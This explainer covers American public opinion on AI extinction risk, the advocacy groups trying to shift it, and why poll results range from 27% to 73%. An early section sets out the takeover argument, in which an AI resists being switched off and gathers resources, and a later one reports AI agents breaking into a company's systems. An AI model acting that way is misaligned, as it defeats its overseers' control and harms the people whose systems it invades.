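# Public opinion on AI risk and how advocacy groups try to change it

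## What the terms mean and who is trying to change minds

Public opinion on AI risk covers what people outside the field believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence, how much those dangers matter to them compared with other issues, and whether they do anything about it. Since 2023, a small but growing number of organisations have tried to change that opinion. Some want a pause in the development of the most capable systems, others want a permanent ban, and at least one mainly wants ordinary people to have a vote on the matter. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few have ranked it among the issues that decide their vote. Researchers have studied how campaigns change minds for decades but have tested messages about AI risk for only a few years, so much of the evidence on persuading people about AI comes from elections, climate campaigns and similar efforts.

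### Existential risk

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Extinction risk* covers only the dying out. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts with what the leading companies say they plan to build, which is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of it. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably check what goals the training produces. A system whose goal differed from the one its makers intended would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, and to gather money, computers and influence, because those help with almost any goal. Its makers could spot and correct the mistake if the system were weaker than they are, but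 they might not get the chance if it were much more capable. Serious researchers disagree about how likely this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, published under the book's name by the organisers of a Washington march, repeats the claim for any superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, are less certain but worried enough to warn the public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the fear is misplaced.

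Some campaigners know that their argument sounds far-fetched to newcomers. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a 33-year-old protester named Chris at a London march in November 2026. He told a reporter that a superintelligence might wipe out human life while seeking power for some purpose of its own, and he apologised more than once for how much like science fiction this sounded.

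### Belief, salience and action

Suppose a nurse called Dana tells a pollster that she thinks AI could end humanity and that she would favour a treaty to prevent that. When asked which issues matter most to her, she names rent, childcare and staffing at her hospital. She has never written to a politician about AI, signed a petition about it or let it affect her vote. A campaigner who counts beliefs would count Dana as won over, although her member of Congress has no reason to know what she thinks about AI.

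*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or favours, and Dana is already persuaded. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on, whatever their opinion of it. AI has almost no salience for Dana. *Mobilisation* means getting someone who already agrees to act, for example by signing, calling, marching or voting on the issue. Persuasion and mobilisation can each happen without the other. A frightening film might strengthen Dana's belief but leave her feeling that nothing can be done, while a colleague who invites her to a meeting might get her to act without changing any of her beliefs.

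*Conversion* is a lasting change in belief, priority or action caused by a contact. Both "lasting" and "caused" are hard to establish. If Dana ticks a different box on a survey five minutes after watching a film, that is at most persuasion. To call it conversion, a researcher would have to find the change still there months later and show that the film caused it.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, uses the term "mobilization gap" to describe how common Dana's position is. Its director writes in a funding application on the grant-making site Manifund that majorities are concerned but hardly any of them take part. The organisation had already tried to explain this in June 2025, in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence. The article argued that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that no disaster had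 yet given them a reason to gather.

Part of that diagnosis is now out of date. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The number of new volunteers at PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, doubled after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article relaying the Guardian. That is a large increase for PauseAI, though still tiny compared with the millions of people who tell pollsters they are worried.

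### What an experiment can show

Coxon's warning may not have caused the jump in volunteers that followed it. The warning came after weeks of alarming news about AI agents, and campaigners were recruiting the whole time. Comparing sign-ups before and after the warning can't show how much of the increase was due to each.

Before-and-after surveys have the same problem. If a group polls 1,000 people, shows them a film about extinction risk over the following month, and polls them again, the share who call AI a threat to humanity might rise from 38% to 46% (invented figures). The film may have caused the rise, but a news story could have done so too, or people may think harder about a question the second time they answer it.

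A *randomised experiment* assigns people by chance to receive a message or not. For example, researchers might toss a coin for each of 2,000 people, then show a film about AI to those who get heads and a film of the same length about gardening to those who get tails. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and previous worry about AI, and also in traits that nobody measured. Both groups also live through the same month of news. If 46% of the AI group and 40% of the gardening group then call AI a threat, the film's estimated effect is the difference, 6 percentage points. Suppose that 38% of each group had called AI a threat beforehand. A before-and-after survey of the AI group alone would show a rise of 8 points, which overstates the film's effect by 2 points because the gardening group rose by that much without seeing it.

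Chance can still make the groups differ a little, and the size of the groups determines how much. The standard error of a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

In the film example this is about 2.2 points, which puts the true effect between 2 and 10 points with the usual 95% confidence. Estimates from smaller groups are less precise. Social Change Lab's application budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions per study, with one study in the United States and one in Britain. If each country has its own 1,600, each condition gets about 200 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two messages is close to ten points either way. An experiment of that size can identify a message that does far better than the rest, but it can't reliably rank eight messages.

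Even in a randomised study, people who have just watched a campaign film may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which survey researchers call a *demand effect*. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for observed behaviour. Social Change Lab's design measures both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. The group still lists the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise anyone outside it, and it proposed to check its results against interviews with campaigners and the history of earlier movements over technology.

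Campaigners could randomise more of their work than they do. ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign (Andrea 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). That rate doesn't show how much difference the briefings made, because lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation, and some might have signed after reading a letter. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing half of a list of lawmakers to approach in spring, leaving the other half until autumn, and counting supporters in each half over the summer.

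Researchers sometimes cannot assign events at random. They cannot choose which towns hold a large march, for example. A *natural experiment* uses an accident in place of random assignment, and the standard example is rain. Bad weather on the day keeps marchers at home in some towns but not others, and it has nothing to do with how those towns were going to vote. Researchers can therefore compare later votes in wet and dry towns that had the same chance of rain beforehand. The method depends on rain having affected votes only through the march. If rain also stopped a rival rally that afternoon, the comparison no longer isolates the march's effect.

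### The organisations

MIRI is by far the oldest of the campaigning groups, but it spent most of its history on technical theory. Larger-scale public campaigning began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, credits the letter with inspiring Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur. He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May, according to the group's *About Us* page. The same month, the Center for AI Safety issued a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed.

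PauseAI holds only lawful protests, and it lost two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to practise civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The two founded Stop AI in 2024. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its methods to those of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, was sentenced to two weeks in jail. She and her fellow organisers have since begun to shift their attention from the companies to the city's legislators, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced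 to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

ControlAI grew out of an AI start-up called Conjecture and holds no demonstrations. It is also the strictest of the groups about keeping to its subject, and supports only policies that deal with extinction. It gives a moratorium on data centres as an example of a policy it does not support.

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* dates its founding to the end of 2025, while a Croatian article on Srednja.hr dates the launch to January 2026 and describes the group as fighting for a ban on AI. In its *About Us*, the group denies being against AI and asks for citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear from experts and then decide, with the government bound to carry out the result.

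| Organisation | Founded | What it wants | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | An international treaty banning superintelligence | Books, research, draft treaty text |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | No superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | Open letters, grants, lobbying |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Priority for extinction risk on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | Research, expert statements |
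| PauseAI | May 2023 | A pause on frontier AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest, national chapters |
| ControlAI | 2023 | A global ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers, helping constituents write to them |
| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent ban on AGI | Civil disobedience |
| Pull The Plug | Late 2025 | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, disrupting industry events |
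| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Government regulation of advanced AI | Opinion polls |
| Seismic Foundation | By 2025 | Wider public concern about AI | Surveys of audiences, communications |
| Social Change Lab | 2022 | Evidence that campaigners can use | Message experiments, studies of movements |

Newer groups have joined them. MIRI proposed a draft treaty in May 2026, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968. By November, a group called Stop The AI Race was calling for a treaty between Washington and Beijing at rallies it had announced for about twenty cities. An AFP dispatch in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) reports both the proposal and the rallies. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and the group wants federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside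 OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop The AI Race, the Women's March and National Nurses United among its partners.

These coalitions include both people who fear extinction and people who object to what AI is already doing. In early December 2026, Pull the Plug was advertising a march through London. The grievances in its *Let People Control AI* were misinformation, surveillance, data centres, stolen copyright and environmental harm. Joining the march is a way of acting on AI, but attendance figures don't show whether marchers have any view on existential risk.

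Advocacy groups also face organised opposition. The best-known opponent in the United States is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it works against politicians who favour strict regulation of AI. Other opponents have no commercial interest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think extinction warnings are mistaken because they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, leaving institutions time to adapt. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, thinks the warnings distract from people whom AI is harming now. The two sides overlap, however. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the AI safety community, is also one of Stop AI's most prominent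 supporters, according to Transformer's guide.

### Who pays for the evidence

Groups with a stake in the results pay for many of the polls and message tests in this field. The AI Policy Institute advocates regulation and publishes polls showing public support for it. Social Change Lab promised prospective funders results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and offered to advise at least two advocacy groups. ControlAI compiles the figures on its own success. Interested parties also fund journalism. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work, and that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. Polls commissioned by AI companies or industry committees warrant as much caution as these sources.

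Poll sponsors seldom need to invent results, since they can choose which questions to ask, how to word and order them, and which answers to publicise. Others can distort the results further when they repeat them. For example, Stop AI's proposal to governments cites AI Policy Institute polls from 2023 as proof that most people already want AI development to stop. The answers it quotes are majorities for slowing AI down and for having regulators prevent superintelligence. A person could give both answers and still want work on ordinary AI to continue.

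Readers can check a sponsored poll by reading the full question and its answer options, then looking for a similar question from a pollster with no stake in the result. If the two polls agree, the sponsor hardly matters. If only the sponsor's poll finds a large majority, the wording is the most likely reason. Randomised experiments are somewhat safer, because a slanted question inflates the answers of both groups, and much of the slant drops out when the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's. But the sponsor still chose the messages and the measure of success, and may not have published disappointing results. An experiment is therefore more trustworthy if the researchers announced their plan in advance and reported every message they tried, and a result that embarrasses the sponsor is more trustworthy still.

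## What polls ask about AI risk and why their numbers differ

Pollsters with no stake in the result can also get very different numbers. Four national polls in 2026 measured how seriously Americans take the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, and their headline figures ranged from 27% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Earlier that month, the London firm Public First ran a poll for Politico in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In October, 33% told ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain's *25% of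 voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll by the political magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | What people rated | Answers in the headline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, by telephone | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
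| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, online | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | The likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

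A campaigner who quotes 73% and a sceptic who quotes 27% are both reporting a real poll accurately.

### Sampling error

A pollster interviews a small sample of the population, and a different sample would have given a slightly different result. The *margin of error* describes how large that variation is likely to be. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, at 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ).

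Pollsters usually set p to 0.5, which gives the largest margin, and quote that one figure for the whole poll. For the 2,064 people in the Politico poll, the calculation is

1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5/2,064 ) = 1.96 × 0.0110 = 0.0216,

or about ±2.2 percentage points. Sampling error alone would therefore put the true value of Politico's 63% somewhere between about 61% and 65%.

Actual margins are wider than this because no pollster gets a simple random sample. If too few young men answer, for example, the pollster counts each one who did as more than one person, so the result depends heavily on a few people. The *design effect* is the factor by which such adjustments increase the variance, so the margin is multiplied by its square root. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults. The simple formula gives a margin of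 ±2.7 points, and multiplying by √1.68 raises it to ±3.5, the same as for a simple random sample of about 790 people. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published a margin of ±4.1 for 963 voters in July, compared with ±3.2 from the simple formula. Its September poll about AI had a margin of ±3.5, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

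These corrections are far too small to explain the spread. The Argument's poll and Quinnipiac's differ by 46 points. If The Argument's poll had a design effect of 2, which is larger than in either of those examples, its margin of error would be about ±2.5 points, and the margin on the difference between the two polls would be √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points.

The formula also doesn't account for who agrees to take part. Many online pollsters use volunteers who have signed up with survey companies, and those volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct. That could move a result by several points, but it isn't the main explanation here either. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers and Ipsos recruits its panel from random addresses, yet their figures are still 40 points apart.

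### Concern, risk and likelihood

Suppose Dana, the nurse who told a pollster that AI could end humanity, puts the chance of that at 15% over the next ten years. Her estimate would be consistent with that of Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who said in September that the chance was above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Dana would presumably tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, since most people would worry about a 15% chance that everyone dies. She might call the risk significant in the Politico poll and high in the ABC one. But she would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely, because she thinks it probably won't happen. The voters outside The Argument's 27% could therefore include many people as alarmed as Dana, so the figure is a poor measure of how many Americans are worried.

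Quinnipiac's 73% has the opposite weakness, because it includes anyone who is at least somewhat concerned that future systems could potentially threaten human survival. A person can have that concern without expecting AI to kill everyone or come close to it. They might also be worried about terrorists using AI to design a pandemic, rather than about an uncontrolled AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. A group that campaigns about loss of control therefore can't assume that everyone in the 73% shares its view of the danger.

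It also matters whether a question specifies a time frame. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years could truthfully call extinction likely but feel no concern. To address this, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50 in an early poll of 2,444 adults. The four questions from 2026, as reported, specify no time frame.

One question can produce most of the range in the table, depending on which answers a headline combines. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reported that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. An editor could have written that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that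 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. Politico chose 63% and described these people as saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day." Read literally, that description also covers the 15% who saw a very small risk, which would raise the figure to 78%.

The polls agree much more closely on the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were *very* concerned, in Politico's 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and in ABC's 33% saw a high risk. The Argument's 27% is somewhat lower, which makes sense if "likely" means more than an even chance. About a third of Americans seem to take the possibility of extinction very seriously, and roughly another third give it some weight when a pollster raises it.

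The ABC figure may be a little low because respondents rated extinction alongside other AI risks. Of these respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Someone who has just called hacking a high risk may choose a lower answer for extinction to show that they think it is less likely.

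### People without a settled opinion

Many people who answer these questions have not thought much about the subject. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how much they had heard or read about AI, and 48% said a lot, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all. Those who had heard only a little can still answer a question about extinction, but they may be forming their opinion as they answer.

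Pollsters can let such people say that they don't know. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival. In the Politico poll, 85% chose one of the five levels of risk, and the other 15% were presumably unsure. Among those who gave an answer, 74% were at least somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's poll (73/98) and 74% saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's (63/85). The match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but "don't know" answers alone could account for the ten-point gap between the polls' original figures.

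A "don't know" option can attract far more than 15% of answers. In April 2025, 54% of people said they did not know enough to say whether the leaders of AI development represented their interests, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies, only about 2% had no opinion. Public awareness had grown by then and the second question was easier, but a difference this large suggests that the first question explicitly offered a "don't know" option.

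Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. The two questions are not identical, but it seems that many people who picked a side in Quinnipiac's poll would have chosen a middle answer if offered one.

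People who have no opinion are also more open to suggestions in the question. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and named weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of those asked, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Some of those who said yes may never have connected AI with biological weapons until they read the question.

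The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey shows how hard it can be to interpret opinions that people form in this way. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Before asking about "superhuman AI", the firm described it as systems that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of themselves. It then listed six risks and asked whether each was a good reason not to develop the technology. For potential human extinction, 66% said yes, compared with 61% for a "transformation of human society and values". The other four risks fell in between. If people had considered the matter carefully, the gap between extinction and a change in values would surely have been larger than five points. Many were probably reacting to the general idea of a serious risk.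 Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. They may have thought extinction too improbable to matter, or lost track of the negatives in the question.

*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, and is probably strongest among people who have no firm view. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.5% of people agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both statements. They might be right, because AI could easily have both kinds of outcome, but quoting only one of the statements would misrepresent their views.

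The same caution applies to a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that supports strict AI rules. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. The statement is hedged with "could", "eventually" and "a risk", and respondents were asked whether they agreed with it. To measure the effect of agreement bias, a pollster could give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI will never pose such a risk, and check whether around 60% disagree.

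### Question order and the news

Earlier questions in a poll can affect answers to later ones. After critics raised this concern about an early poll on extinction in 2023, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than people, moved a question about pausing AI research to after the one on extinction, and began by asking how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. Concern about AI was about the same in both polls. This is some evidence that question order alone does not explain concern about extinction, although YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled each other out.

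Some of the difference between The Argument's figure and the later ones may be a real change in opinion, because the news could have made people more worried about extinction. The Argument finished its poll in early June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Public First began Politico's poll on 13 September, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended a week later, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported.

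These events can't explain most of the difference, though. ABC's poll took place in October, after all of them, and its figure was only six points above The Argument's. Over the same period, the share of people telling Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. It was 55% in March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% in September.

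### Slow down, pause, ban or regulate

Policy questions vary just as much, mainly because pollsters offer different alternatives. The mildest questions ask only about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults more directly whether slowing AI development would be a good thing. 55% said it would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while about a third were unsure or didn't answer.

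Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it down. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow down, but most also said that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Some people must hold both views, which would conflict if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Quinnipiac probably found more support for stopping because its option was temporary and gave a reason.

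In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that each option included an argument. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The poll didn't include the option of slowing down, which nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents preferred, so people who wanted that had to choose pausing, continuing or "don't know". Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Public First put the same choice to people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and about half in each country favoured a pause.

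The Future of Life Institute's survey, conducted by Bryson Gillette, found more support for a pause than Politico's did. Part of the reason is probably that its respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, while Politico's could choose only one. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. This is different from the survey's 64% figure, which combines people who said that superhuman AI should never be developed (30%) with those who said that companies should develop it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe (about 34%). Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both that and a pause. Among people who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do, a pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some of them may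 have supported every approach they were offered.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
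| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until proven safe | Just under two thirds support |

Opponents of regulation usually argue that strict rules would let China win, and polls testing this argument have produced very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos found a similar split of 73% to 23% between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world. But when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether limited regulation or strict rules that might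 allow China to become the world leader in AI were the bigger risk, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules and 23% were not sure. Fox asked people to choose between careful and rapid development, and it is hard to oppose being careful. Napolitan's question presented Chinese leadership as a possible consequence of strict rules, and the lead for regulation was 10 points, compared with about 60 in the Fox poll.

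Some researchers give people the arguments before asking for their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) takes respondents through the benefits of AI and then the concerns about it, including some experts' worries about highly intelligent systems. The results are useful as a guide to what people might think after a balanced public debate. They don't measure current opinion, because most people have never had such a briefing.

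### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows most clearly how much people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The institute, which advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online volunteer panels on 10–11 June, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. Most of its policy questions asked people to choose between two approaches, and the institute says it set each option against its strongest objection.

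It tested three approaches in pairs. The first was mandatory safety and security standards, including safeguards to prevent AI from helping make bioweapons or evading human control. The second was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8%, not sure 14% |
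| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards 66%, ban 21%, not sure 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17%, not sure 20% |

The same ban has the support of 63% of voters when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards. These results are consistent, since a voter who ranks standards first, the ban second and no regulation last would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. If everyone who prefers the ban to standards also prefers it to no regulation, then 42% of voters chose the ban only in the first question. Up to 13% of all voters may be in this group only because they were unsure whether they preferred standards or the ban, so between 29% and 42% have that ranking. These voters want rules and would accept a ban if it were the only way to get any. An organisation that campaigns for a ban could truthfully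 cite the 63% as majority support, but it would lose most of that support if a politician proposed mandatory standards.

The pattern also appears in the institute's questions about local data centres. Respondents preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would be subject to safety requirements and other safeguards, they preferred the data centres to a ban by 47% to 38%.

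The institute also tested how much a question's format changes support for federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across five forced choices and three questions that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. Agreement was higher, between 82% and 86%, on three agree-or-disagree statements about human control. In one of them, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory standards, even though the ban would also make companies wait for evidence of safety before building something more powerful. Agreement bias may have raised the 82%, but the lack of an alternative probably raised it more, since people could agree without giving anything up.

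The forced choices are a better guide to voters' preferences than the statements, but they are also slanted. The institute's report lists the usual arguments against regulation, which are faster drug discovery, cheaper legal and medical expertise, help for small businesses and competition with China. The no-regulation option, as the report describes it, used none of these and instead made users responsible for illegal activity, which is unlikely to be the industry's main argument. The 78% to 8% result might have been closer if the option had made a better case for leaving companies alone. The 21% for a ban is easier to trust, because the alternative was a policy that many supporters of a ban also like.

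### What holds whatever the wording

In all of these polls, more people favour restraint than speed. The margin is narrowest in Napolitan's poll, at 43% to 33%, on a question that presented Chinese leadership as a possible result of strict rules. When people can choose between safeguards and a ban, far more choose safeguards, and few want AI development to end permanently. Majority support for a pause is less certain, since most people back one when they can support several policies at once, but not when they have to choose between pausing and continuing.

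No wording of the extinction question led a majority to call extinction likely or the risk high. But few people rule it out. Only 7% of Politico's respondents saw no risk at all, and 11% of Quinnipiac's were not at all concerned.

The gap between the parties depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 17% of Kamala Harris's voters and the same share of Donald Trump's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk. Both groups preferred a pause to continuing, Harris voters by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. Republicans and Democrats differed by one percentage point on the AI Policy Institute's statement about building smarter-than-human AI only once companies can control it.

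Ratings of urgency are less reliable than any of these findings. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in late May that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Within days, The Argument began a poll in which only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues.

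## How opinion has moved since 2023, and what moved it

Differences in wording can put two polls on the same subject 46 points apart, so a change over time means little unless the same pollster asked the same question in the same words both times. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time, and its own charts rely on two questions that YouGov repeats twice a year. Some early polls can't serve as a baseline because they worded their questions differently. Rethink Priorities, for example, adapted and extended YouGov's questions in April 2023, so its results don't belong in YouGov's series.

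An annual survey can give a false impression of change when it adds new questions. Chapman University first included questions specifically about AI in its yearly survey of American fears in 2026. That April, harm from AI to politics ranked third, with 51.9% afraid of it, and harm to the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους των*, a Greek article on the survey, reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but nobody knows where those fears would have ranked a year earlier.

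### General opinion of AI

The share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction followed in the spring of 2023. Pew's yearly surveys are too far apart to show how much ChatGPT and the warnings each contributed.

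Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's series starts in April 2025, when 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. By March 2026, 55% did.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
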